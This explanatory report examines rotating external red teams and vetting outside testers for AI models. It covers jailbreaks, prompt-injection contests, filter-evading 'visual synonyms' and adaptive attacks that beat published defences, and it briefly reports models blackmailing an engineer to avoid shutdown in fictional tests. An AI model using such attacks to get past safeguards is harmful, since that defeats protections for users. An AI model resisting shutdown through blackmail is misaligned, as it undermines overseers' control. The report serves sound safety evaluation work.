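# Rotating external red teams and vetting outside security researchers for AI model assessment

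## What is an external red team, and what does it mean to rotate one?

An external red team is a group of people from outside an AI company who attack the company's model, or the safeguards around it, to find failures before malicious users do. Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful outputs or actions, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. The developer, the company that builds the model, usually chooses who may test it, and can bring back the same people for every new model or change them. Rotation is the planned replacement of some or all of the outside testers.

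In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, were expanding their work with third-party evaluators, but that questions remained about the state of the science and the field's independence.

The colour in the name comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s, and AI developers borrowed it from there. Majumdar and his co-authors think something was lost when red teaming, which began as a method for challenging a whole plan, came to mean mostly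 hunting for flaws in an existing model. In a typical exercise, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, testers learn what the model is not supposed to do and then try a series of prompting strategies to make it do that. An input that succeeds is called a jailbreak, and one that works across many harmful requests is called a universal jailbreak.

### Benchmarks and break-ins

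A red team chooses each attempt based on the result of the last one, whereas a benchmark gives every model the same predetermined prompts and usually scores the responses automatically. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator, gives the example of a social media platform that wants to know whether a chatbot for children can produce pornography. If testers notice that misspelt prompts get past the filter, they can explore that weakness further, and the platform can then extend its list of forbidden prompts. However, the results of two exercises that use different attacks can't be compared on a single scale.

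Red-team findings also depend on who does the attacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the team's composition, its instructions and the number of attack rounds among the things that can significantly change what red teaming finds. There is no similar reason to rotate the people who run a benchmark. But programs can now generate attacks in bulk, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that such methods blur the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking.

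AI red teaming also differs from penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break into a network or an application under a defined threat model. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes penetration testing, which covers exploitability, impact and remediation, from AI red teaming, which looks at harmful outputs, unsafe behaviour and evasion of policy. A model can output a dangerous laboratory protocol even when every server it runs on is secure. Penetration testing is also the older practice, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) contrasts the mature frameworks of cyber red teaming with a fragmented AI practice that lacks standard methods.

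Attackers can combine the two kinds of attack when a model operates a computer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, found two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. The testers first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

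### Who the outsiders are

Some external red teamers are individuals. The Financial Times (2023) interviewed more than a dozen people who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. They included academics, teachers, lawyers, risk analysts and security researchers, mostly in the United States and Europe, and each had spent 10 to 40 hours on the work over several months. For the later GPT-4o, OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages, according to its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The same person can test several releases. The security company ControlPlane lists four OpenAI releases that one of its employees helped test.

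Developers also recruit academic groups. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) introduces Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which works with universities, researchers and regional experts. Specialist firms sell testing as a service. Irregular, for example, runs cybersecurity exercises on OpenAI's models (OpenAI, 2026). Government institutes such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) bring national security expertise that a company would struggle to hire.

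In an open contest, the organiser offers prize money and has much less control over who takes part. OpenAI offered a $500,000 prize pool for new vulnerabilities in two models whose weights it had published, according to *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025). *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company runs an arena with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from several leading developers. A similar arrangement is the bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report.

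### One round, from the guest list to the retest

A round is a fixed period in which a stated group of testers tests a stated model version. OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 is close to a textbook example, though it is called a bug bounty. According to VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*, testing ran from April 28 to July 27, 2026, on that model in one desktop application, with a top reward of $25,000 for a universal jailbreak.

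*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) divides a round of red teaming into four steps, beginning with the choice of testers. The developer's staff first decide which harms to worry about and who might cause them, then look for suitable testers. For GPT-4, the priorities were natural science, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misinformation and biased pictures mattered more. Outside testers can widen this agenda, but they start from it, as would their replacements.

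Next the developer picks the model version. Testing an early snapshot without safety training shows the developer the model's underlying capabilities, though failures found at that stage may have disappeared by release. Testing a version with safeguards in place shows what still gets past them. Only the released product fully matches what users encounter, but by then they are already using it. Testers may see several versions in one campaign, as OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) notes, but Apollo Research complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often got only the final version, shortly before launch. Testers also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues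 note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

The testers then receive an interface and instructions, which may leave them free to explore or may name the harms to look for and the form the findings should take. The wording of the instructions can affect the results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took instructions from five real exercises, rewrote them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and gave the resulting 45 sets to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. More attacks succeeded when the instructions included examples of harm, and fewer when they included explicit definitions of harm. The vaguest and the most specific requests both did better than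 those in between. Because the attacker was an AI, the size of the effect on human testers is an open question. Still, a developer that changes its testers and rewrites its instructions in the same round will have trouble telling which change led to a new finding.

During the test, each person records what they find, usually including the prompt, the output, the type of harm, and a severity rating with a reason for it. The developer must then decide whether each example breaks an existing policy, calls for a new one, or is acceptable. OpenAI also turns some of the prompts into automated tests for later models.

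Repair comes after these four steps. In one DALL-E round, testers got sexual images past the defences with "visual synonyms" (roughly, innocent words for things that look like the forbidden thing), and OpenAI reinforced the defences before release. OpenAI has since asked outside assessors to give it time to fix what they find before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

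Not every organisation checks whether its fixes worked. Carnegie Mellon University (2024) found that some stopped after a single round of red teaming, while others used early results to decide where to look next. The best-documented retesting comes from UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse between May and August 2025. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The work involved meetings about once a week and more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak against the full system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warning flags. This is good evidence that the safeguards had become harder for UK AISI to beat. By the strict definition, each new prototype began a new round, and UK AISI was the attacker in every round.

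### How much a tester can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) sets out the usual terms for levels of access. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and studies outputs, much as a customer would. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers set during training). The tester can then, for example, alter the model's internal activity while it answers to see whether a model that refuses a dangerous request is able to carry it out. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

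Definitions of black-box, grey-box and white-box access vary slightly between papers. The 2024 paper counts the ability to fine-tune (retrain) a model as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box when testers only supply their own training examples. They also class access to a "helpful-only" model, one without the training to refuse harmful requests, as black-box, since the tester still sees only the outputs. OpenAI gave UK AISI such models, so testers can have generous access without seeing a model's internals. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes something closer to grey-box access, in which government testers could read the scores that the company's filters assigned to their attempts and adjust their attacks accordingly. Most outsiders get less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party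 access as often black-box only and at the developer's discretion.

### What the outsiders are for

A developer may give outsiders jobs other than attacking safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides outside assessment into three functions.

- **Confirmation** checks the developer's own work. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, outside assessors reviewed its method for estimating how dangerous a malicious user could make them, as OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) relates.
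- **Robustness** means testing the developer's safety claims by different methods, which the assessor selects. The Forum puts adversarial testing here, and so most red teaming.
- **Supplementation** lends the developer skills or hands it lacks. A biosecurity specialist who designs a test for the company's own staff to run is supplementing.

The case for new people seems strongest for robustness, where they are useful because they may try an approach the developer has not. Someone who repeats a calculation to confirm it must be competent and independent, but hardly needs new ideas.

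### Four arrangements that pass for rotation

The simplest way to rotate a red team is to replace all of it, so that nobody who attacked the last version of a model attacks the next. The newcomers are a fresh team if they have never attacked this developer's models and have not seen earlier findings. A well-meaning developer can easily break the second condition. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, suggests giving adversarial testers documentation of known vulnerabilities so that they do not waste effort on them. Testers who have read it start with their predecessors' ideas, even though they are new to the model.

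A developer can also replace part of the team. This changes who attacks the model, and the change is greater when there are more newcomers and they work more independently. If the veterans brief the newcomers at the start and assign their work, the attacks may change less than the team's membership.

A developer can instead draw a new subset of testers from a standing pool, and the public commitment that comes nearest to rotation describes this arrangement. In its 2023 call for applications to its Red Teaming Network, OpenAI told candidates that it would not contact every member for every project, that five hours a year could be enough, and that it would "emphasize new perspectives in subsequent red teaming campaigns". How new those perspectives are depends on the pool. If it holds 100 people, nobody joins, and the developer draws 20 at random each time, about one tester in five will have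 attacked its models before by the second round, three in five by the fifth, and nearly nine in ten by the tenth (the expected share in round *n* is 1 − 0.8^(*n*−1)). A developer that deliberately picks people it has not yet used runs out after five rounds. After that, it must admit new members to keep rotating, because a closed pool changes only when each person attacks. Even members who have not yet been called may not bring new perspectives, because OpenAI invited the network to discuss red teaming practices and findings among themselves.

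The external testers who attack a model before launch sometimes change without any plan to rotate them. Anthropic had worked with UK AISI on earlier models but left it out of pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. An institute may also return year after year while its staff turn over. A developer that says it has kept or changed its testers should therefore say whether it means organisations or people.

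The remaining arrangement adds a fresh team beside a standing team, whose testers return each round. This isn't strictly rotation, since nobody leaves, but it does change who attacks. It also allows a comparison that replacement rules out. CSET points out that results shift with the model, its safeguards and the make-up of the team, so when all of these change between rounds, it is hard to tell which one affected the results. If two teams attack the same version with the same access, instructions and time, the main difference is the testers. Existing programmes do not quite do this. Anthropic runs public bug bounties alongside its government testers, and says the bounties bring in many varied reports while the expert teams uncover subtler attacks. But it also gave the government teams details of its safeguard architecture and a list of documented vulnerabilities, so some of that difference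 may come from the extra information.

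## Why can a model pass the same testers and still be unsafe?

When a standing red team reports which attacks work, the developer repairs the model against them, so the team's best ideas are blocked the next time it tests. If the team then finds nothing, the model may be safer in general, or it may only be safer against these particular people. The second outcome is overfitting to testers, in which safeguards improve more against the attacks that known testers use than against attacks in general. The term comes from machine learning, where a model overfits if it does well on examples it has seen and worse on new ones.

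### How a tester's prompt becomes part of the next test

OpenAI turns some of its testers' prompts into automated tests and has documented most of this loop. Ahmad and colleagues describe how it worked for DALL-E 3. Testers with open-ended instructions found gaps in three areas: images suited to misinformation, jailbreaks that produced sexual content, and pictures of self-harm. For some of these areas, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the testers' own. DALL-E 3 uses a language model to write the request for the image generator, and GPT-4 also judged whether that language model had refused each bad prompt or rewritten it well enough.

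A test like this is appealing largely because OpenAI can repeat it on later versions without bringing the testers back, and human red teaming takes a lot of time and money. But OpenAI can also use the same reports to design the fix. When GPT-4o's testers noticed that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice in its answers, OpenAI used their data in developing both the safeguard against this and the test that detects it.

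If the same testers return for the next round, the repair, the automated test and the human attackers all draw on one set of ideas. When neither the automated test nor the testers find a problem, the developer has something closer to one confirmation that the repair worked than two. Ahmad and colleagues document how this could happen, but they don't report that it did happen at OpenAI, and the prompts that GPT-4 added do widen the original set somewhat.

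The whole loop can also run without people. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI attacker that builds harmful requests by combining items from fixed lists of topics, personas, goals and tactics, and gives more weight to the items that work. The researchers used its successes to retrain a small language model, along with the reward model that scores the language model's answers during training. In a second round, the same attacker's rate of finding failures was 4.3%, down from 63.5%. The drop is certainly a sign of repair. *ARES* presents it as a sign of comprehensive repair, but the attacker worked from the same lists both times, so the drop gives little evidence about attacks that the lists leave out. The model also improved on several separate safety benchmarks, which is better evidence of broad repair.

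### A hundred families of attack

A made-up example shows how far a team's results can drift from the true attack success rate. Suppose there are 100 families of attack on a model, each a group of attacks that work for the same reason, and 50 of these families succeed. A standing team knows 20 families, 10 of which succeed. The team therefore measures a success rate of 50%, which at this point matches the true rate.

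The developer then fixes all 10, and nothing else changes. When the team retries its 20 families, none works, so its measured success rate falls from 50% to 0%. But 40 of the 100 families still work, so the true rate has only fallen to 40%. The team's figure is 40 percentage points too low, even though the testers did their job properly.

Suppose a new team now tests the model with 20 families drawn at random from the 100. It should expect 20 × 0.4 = 8 successes, and the chance that it finds none is less than 1 in 100,000. On average, the standing team already knew 4 of these families, which are now closed. The other 16 are new, and half of those work. The new team is therefore useful for the families it doesn't share with the standing team. If its members had trained in the same places as the standing team and shared 15 of their 20 families with it, they would expect only 2.5 successes,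 and the developer would have gained little by replacing every tester.

So far in this example, each fix has closed only one family. Real fixes may close more, because training a model to refuse one kind of trick may teach it to refuse related ones. The table shows what happens if the 10 fixes also close some of the 40 working families that nobody reported.

| Share of the 40 unreported families that the fixes also close | Families that still work | Standing team's successes | Fresh team's expected successes | Chance that a fresh team finds nothing |
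|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | below 0.001% |
| Half | 20 | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 4 | 0 of 20 | 0.8 of 20 | 40% |
| All | 0 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 100% |

The standing team reports zero in every row, whether the developer has found a deep fix or merely blocked ten known tricks. The fresh team's result helps distinguish the two, but if four attack families still work, a fresh team has a 40% chance of missing all of them.

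In the example, rotation alone makes slow progress. If a different random team tests each round and the developer closes only what that team finds, each round removes about a fifth of the remaining attack families, so getting from 40 working families to about four takes ten rounds. A fix that also closes nine in ten of the unreported families does this in one round. Better fixes therefore help more than extra testers, but the developer needs testers with new attacks to learn whether a fix blocks attacks that no one reported.

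Several assumptions here are simplified. In reality, some attacks are much easier to think of than others, and some do far more harm. The least realistic assumption is probably that the standing team learns nothing between rounds, since a good tester who finds an old attack blocked will try to think of a new one.

In the software security experiments in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), one AI agent attacked a program, another repaired it, and the first attacked again. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one round, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the repair and found a way past it. The attacker could see exactly what the defender had changed, which people testing a chatbot seldom can, and the rounds were parts of continuing contests, not separate trials. Still, the experiments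 show that a returning attacker can keep winning. The trouble in the hundred-family example comes from repeating the same attacks, which returning testers need not do. They are more likely to do it if they have only a week or are asked to confirm that the earlier problems are gone.

### How far does a fix carry?

Everything in the table depends on whether fixes generalise, and some encouraging evidence suggests they can. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defence trained on three families of harmful prompt: plain harmful requests, jailbreak templates written by people, and attack strings generated by an algorithm. When trained only on the plain requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% when trained on all three. Training on either of the other families alone did slightly better than training on plain requests alone. This defence seems to belong near the bottom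 of the table. But the experimenters fixed all three families in advance, and nobody adapted an attack to the defence.

The developer's choice of training data also matters. Anthropic had found that AI models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared ways of fixing this. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training the model on a different task, advising people on their own ethical dilemmas, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. The experiment tested the model's own conduct, not its resistance to jailbreaks, but it shows that a narrow fix and a broad one can pass the same test. OpenAI reports that training models to show beneficial traits improved their behaviour well outside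 the training examples and made them harder, though not impossible, to push towards harm with adversarial prompts.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 12 published defences held up when attackers could adapt to them. The defences were meant to stop jailbreaks or prompt injection, in which hostile text hijacks an AI system that reads it. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, the researchers chose the type of automated attack they thought most likely to work and tuned it to that defence. They also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences now failed more than 90% of the time.

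The designers of three of the 12 defences had trained them on examples of known attacks, as developers do with a red-teamed model. One of these defences had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of attacks, and the adaptive attack raised this to 96%. Nasr and colleagues think this happened because the sets of known attacks are very small compared with what an attacker could try, so a defence can easily overfit to them. They add that a defence that stops almost every attack in a public benchmark often turns out to be one of the easiest to beat with a new attack.

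People also did better than software. On a selected subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The human figure is the combined result of a large crowd, so it is weak evidence of what any one participant can find.

These results make the top row of the table look more realistic than the bottom one, at least for defences of that generation. They don't isolate the effect of new people, though, because the attackers also had a great deal of computing power and were free to tailor their attacks. A standing team with the same resources might have done just as well. Nasr and colleagues advise people who design defences to spend time attacking their own work, since designers are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

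### The statistics of a reused test

Statisticians have worked out how quickly a test becomes unreliable with reuse. A machine-learning researcher normally sets aside some data, called a test set or holdout, trains a model on the rest, and then uses the test set to estimate the model's accuracy. The estimate is fair because the researcher chose the model without looking at those examples, which is no longer true if they use the score to improve the model and then rerun the test. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that once information from a test set has leaked to the person building the model, that data can never strictly be a test set again.

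The size of the error depends on whether the researcher chooses the models before seeing any scores. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard rates for *n* test examples and *k* models. If the researcher fixes all the models in advance, the error is at most on the order of √(log *k* / *n*). If each model can depend on earlier scores, the error can be as large as the order of √(*k* / *n*). The second error can be much larger because *k* grows much faster than log *k*.

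For example, suppose 1,000 models guess at random on a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are also random. The luckiest model will score about 51.6%, which is only slightly above its true accuracy of 50%. Now suppose the researcher reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 1,000 models on each question. The vote will score about 60% on this test, but 50% on new questions. It does better on this test because each model's score revealed a little about the answer key, and the vote combined that information.

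The same result can be stated as the amount of data a test needs. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues note in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) that when questions are fixed in advance, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions. When questions depend on earlier answers, it can grow in direct proportion to the number of questions if the analyst just takes ordinary averages. The analyst then needs about as much data as if they had followed the traditional advice to collect a new sample for every question, which few people can do.

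In a follow-up paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) designed a procedure called Thresholdout that limits what an analyst learns from the test set. For each question the analyst submits, the procedure compares the answers from the training data and the test data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they are far apart, the analyst receives the test-data answer with random noise added. This reveals so little about the test set that the analyst can reuse it for an enormous number of questions, provided they don't overfit too often.

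In red teaming, a team's stock of attacks serves as the test set, and each new model version is another query against it. Bringing in fresh testers is equivalent to collecting fresh data. The equivalent of Thresholdout would be testers who keep some attacks to themselves and tell the developer only whether the model withstood them, but a developer can hardly fix a vulnerability without knowing where it is. *Dive into Deep Learning* makes a more practical suggestion, that people who run a series of benchmark contests keep several test sets and, after each round, demote the old one to a tuning set. Old red-team findings could be treated similarly, as a way to check that old vulnerabilities stay fixed but no longer as evidence about new ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes a compatible proposal for formal audits, in which findings would lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer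 held.

The mechanism applies to red teaming better than the formulas do, because the formulas assume that the test examples are a random sample and that the analyst sees only the scores. In red teaming, testers choose their attacks with skill, and the developer sees the attacks and may train the model on them. In the hundred-family example, a single round produced a 40-point gap.

### Learning the habits of particular people

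A model can also adapt to the particular people who wrote its training examples. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three collections of language questions written by paid workers. In two of them, a small group of workers wrote most of the questions. When the researchers gave BERT, a leading language model of the time, the identity of each question's writer, its accuracy rose, for example from 52.2% to 56.4% on a set of science questions called OpenBookQA. BERT could often identify the most prolific writers from their text alone.

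Geva and colleagues then trained the model on questions by some writers and tested it on questions by the others. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for five groups of unseen writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on random selections of the same size. On the other two collections, accuracy dropped in only about half the cases.

To check whether some of those people had just written harder questions, the researchers held back one prolific writer's questions at a time, then moved between 10% and 30% of them into the training data. If the questions were simply hard, this should have made little difference to accuracy on the writer's remaining questions. On the two smaller collections, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had mostly been missing the writer's habits. On the largest collection, with about 400,000 examples from 380 people, accuracy hardly changed. The researchers recommended that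 the people who write the test be different from those who wrote the training data.

BERT is now outdated, but recent work has found the same habits. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four people who each labelled the same sentence pairs and explained their choices. A classifier could identify the author from a single explanation about 57% of the time, against 25% by chance, and from 50 explanations averaged together 96% of the time. Chen and colleagues also found that language models could learn to imitate a particular annotator if trained on that person's past work. A tester's style may likewise be much easier to recognize across fifty reports than in one, and a developer with a standing team can accumulate that many from each tester.

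Nobody in either study was trying to break a model, so it is still a guess that safeguards absorb red teamers' habits in this way, though it seems reasonable where a developer trains on their prompts. The result for the largest collection also suggests a remedy other than rotation, since individual habits may have much less influence when the pool of testers is large, even if the same people keep coming back.

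### The benchmarks that survived

If reusing a test does serious harm, the harm should be obvious in image recognition, where researchers spent almost ten years tuning their models against the same two collections of pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

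The pattern of these losses doesn't fit overfitting. Later models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old pictures, so they should have lost the most accuracy on the new ones, but they lost less than earlier models. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test to about 1.7. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder.

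Similar evidence comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants see their score on one part of the test data throughout a competition, and their score on a second part, used only once, decides the winner. In a 2014 paper, Dwork and colleagues cited differences between the two scores as clear evidence of overfitting. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues later examined 120 competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found little overfitting. Even among the best entries, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions were mostly competitions with very small test sets or with data that the organisers had not split at random.

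There are several explanations for why the worst case doesn't happen. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Testing a thousand similar models therefore reveals much less about the test than testing a thousand different ones. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) adds that a test with many possible labels is harder to overfit than one with two.

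This is good evidence that repeated testing doesn't always ruin a test, so a standing team's results aren't necessarily worthless. But an image classifier doesn't face an opponent. If its true accuracy is one point below its score, it makes one extra mistake in every hundred pictures, which most users can tolerate. A gap that small can matter a great deal in a safeguard, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. If each new attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success after *m* attempts is 1 − 0.99^*m*, or 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. At the 40% rate left over in the hundred-family example, three attempts give a 78% chance.

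This argument shows that small gaps are dangerous, but not that reusing testers creates them. A fresh team could also miss the last 1%. Red teaming may be more prone to overfitting than the benchmarks because a developer sees the successful attacks and can train on them, whereas Kaggle contestants don't see the correct answers for the test data. Recht and colleagues describe training directly on the test set as the extreme case of adapting to it. Red teams also resemble the Kaggle exceptions. One had a test set of about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. A red team may likewise submit thousands of prompts based on the ideas of a couple of dozen testers.

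The objection is stronger for harms that need no attacker. If a developer wants to know how often a chatbot gives ordinary users bad medical advice, the average is the right measure, and a returning team that asks a broad range of questions can probably track it quite well from one version to the next.

In the image benchmarks, accuracy fell on the new pictures even though overfitting was probably not the cause. Similarly, a fresh team that breaks a model the standing team has passed may just be better at breaking models. To tell the difference, both teams would have to attack the model as it was before and after the repairs. In the hundred-family example, the standing team's successes would fall from 10 to none, and the fresh team's from 10 to about 8. A fresh team that was merely more skilled would do better on both versions, while repairs that had generalised would cut both teams' success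 rates by similar proportions.

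## Do different testers find different flaws?

In the hundred-family example, a fresh team helped only by finding attacks the standing team had missed, so the case for rotation depends on how much different testers' findings overlap in practice. Software security has the most data on this, because companies have long paid outsiders to report flaws and recorded who reported what.

### Bug hunters and browsers

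In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public bug bounties on HackerOne, a website that runs them for many organisations, and found that people who moved between programmes kept finding flaws for longer. Within a programme, the frequency of a person's *k*-th rewarded find fell roughly as *k*^−1.85, which makes tenth finds only about 1.4% as common as first finds. When the researchers counted each person's finds across all the programmes, the frequency fell as *k*^−1.05, which makes tenth finds about 9% as common as first finds.

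Maillart and colleagues favour an explanation from an older theory by Brady and colleagues, that each tester's particular combination of skills and habits of mind exposes some flaws and not others. Once testers have found the flaws that suit them, finding more gets much harder, because people can't easily change how they think. Maillart and colleagues therefore advise bounty managers to spend money on recruiting people who have never taken part rather than on keeping those who have done well, which is close to recommending rotation.

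But the curve would look much the same if nobody ran out of ideas. Most participants may be casual and stop after a find or two, while a few professionals keep finding flaws at a steady rate. Bug hunters also have a financial reason to leave. The paper estimates that the expected payoff from staying in one programme falls with each further find, while the payoff from hunting across many programmes slowly rises. Each new programme that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. The researchers had no data on hours worked, so they couldn't tell whether a bug hunter had run out of ideas or left to earn money more easily elsewhere. A red teamer on an hourly wage has less reason to leave, and may stay productive for longer than the curve suggests.

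The number of flaws found in a programme grew with the number of participants to the power of 1.10, so twice as many participants found about 2.1 times as many flaws. This suggests that adding people helps, although large companies with more software to attack probably attract more participants.

Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, compared insiders with outsiders more directly, using 25,358 security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 on Firefox. About half of the Chromium reports and 70% of the Firefox reports came from inside the organisations. The groups' reports differed in the type of weakness, the part of the browser, the severity, the programming language and the release affected. In Chromium, for example, insiders most often reported memory buffer errors,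 where a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory the program has already released. About 79% of outsiders' Chromium reports concerned the stable version that the public uses, compared with 50% of insiders'.

The gap of 29 percentage points isn't trivial, though with this many reports even a trivial difference would pass a statistical test. Some of the gap may come from the testers' jobs rather than the testers themselves, since employees may be expected to check development versions and have automated tools to help them. In Firefox, both groups reported memory buffer errors most often.

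The comparison covers types of flaw, so it doesn't show how many individual flaws both groups found. Rediscovery rates are a better guide to that overlap. Depending on the browser and the release, a second person independently reported between 4% and 12% of the flaws. The true overlap is probably higher, because developers fixed a fifth of the flaws within five days, after which nobody could rediscover them, and bounty programs typically pay nothing for duplicates. Rediscoveries also clustered in the first days after a report. Atefi and colleagues infer that many people quickly find a limited pool of flaws, while others can stay hidden for a long time.

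They also checked which flaws attackers had exploited. They could identify only 37 in Chromium and 18 in Firefox, so the comparison is rough, but the attackers' choices differed from the bug hunters'. The Firefox component that attackers exploited most often was relatively rare in outsiders' reports. New testers can therefore find different flaws from the old ones without their choices being any more like those of attackers.

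### The spread between individuals

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) provides the first large public record of individual red teamers attacking language models. The researchers, at Anthropic, hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks on models that are now obsolete. About 50 of the workers made 80% of the attacks. The researchers also estimated how well each worker drew out harmful answers and found that some were particularly effective.

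One person can write many attacks that all use the same idea. Some workers, whom Anthropic paid per batch, wrote a template asking for an insult that began with a certain letter, then changed the target and the letter each time. The researchers saw no attacks on the models' ability to write code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a class of attack missing from the crowd's data, in which the user asks the model to play a malevolent character. So different people did find a different flaw here, although they were insiders rather than newcomers.

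*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with a similar skew. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models through text planted in emails, files and web pages, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The researchers then searched the successful attacks for near-identical wording that worked in at least three of the 41 scenarios, and found five such groups. In four of the five, a single person had contributed every attack. The attacks in the largest group, which told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Someone else might eventually have thought of this approach, but a developer that hadn't let that one person take part could easily have missed it.

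It is less clear how much of this spread comes from experience. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes a 2025 contest with 217 active participants, a third of whom solved all 11 tasks. Thirty-nine solved their first task within an hour, while 68 took more than a day. The paper suggests that this reflects a strong divide between experienced security practitioners and newcomers. However, the clock started when the contest opened, so some of the slow starters may have joined late.

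Developers have an obvious reason to prefer experienced testers, but choosing for experience can narrow a team. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that applicants to attack Anthropic's filters had to state whether they were new to jailbreaking, hobbyists or full-time bug hunters, and that most of those invited had jailbroken models before. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) cites earlier evidence that crowdworkers test the easiest vulnerabilities, while the experts mostly come from universities and AI companies, so a new expert may well have the same training as the one they replace.

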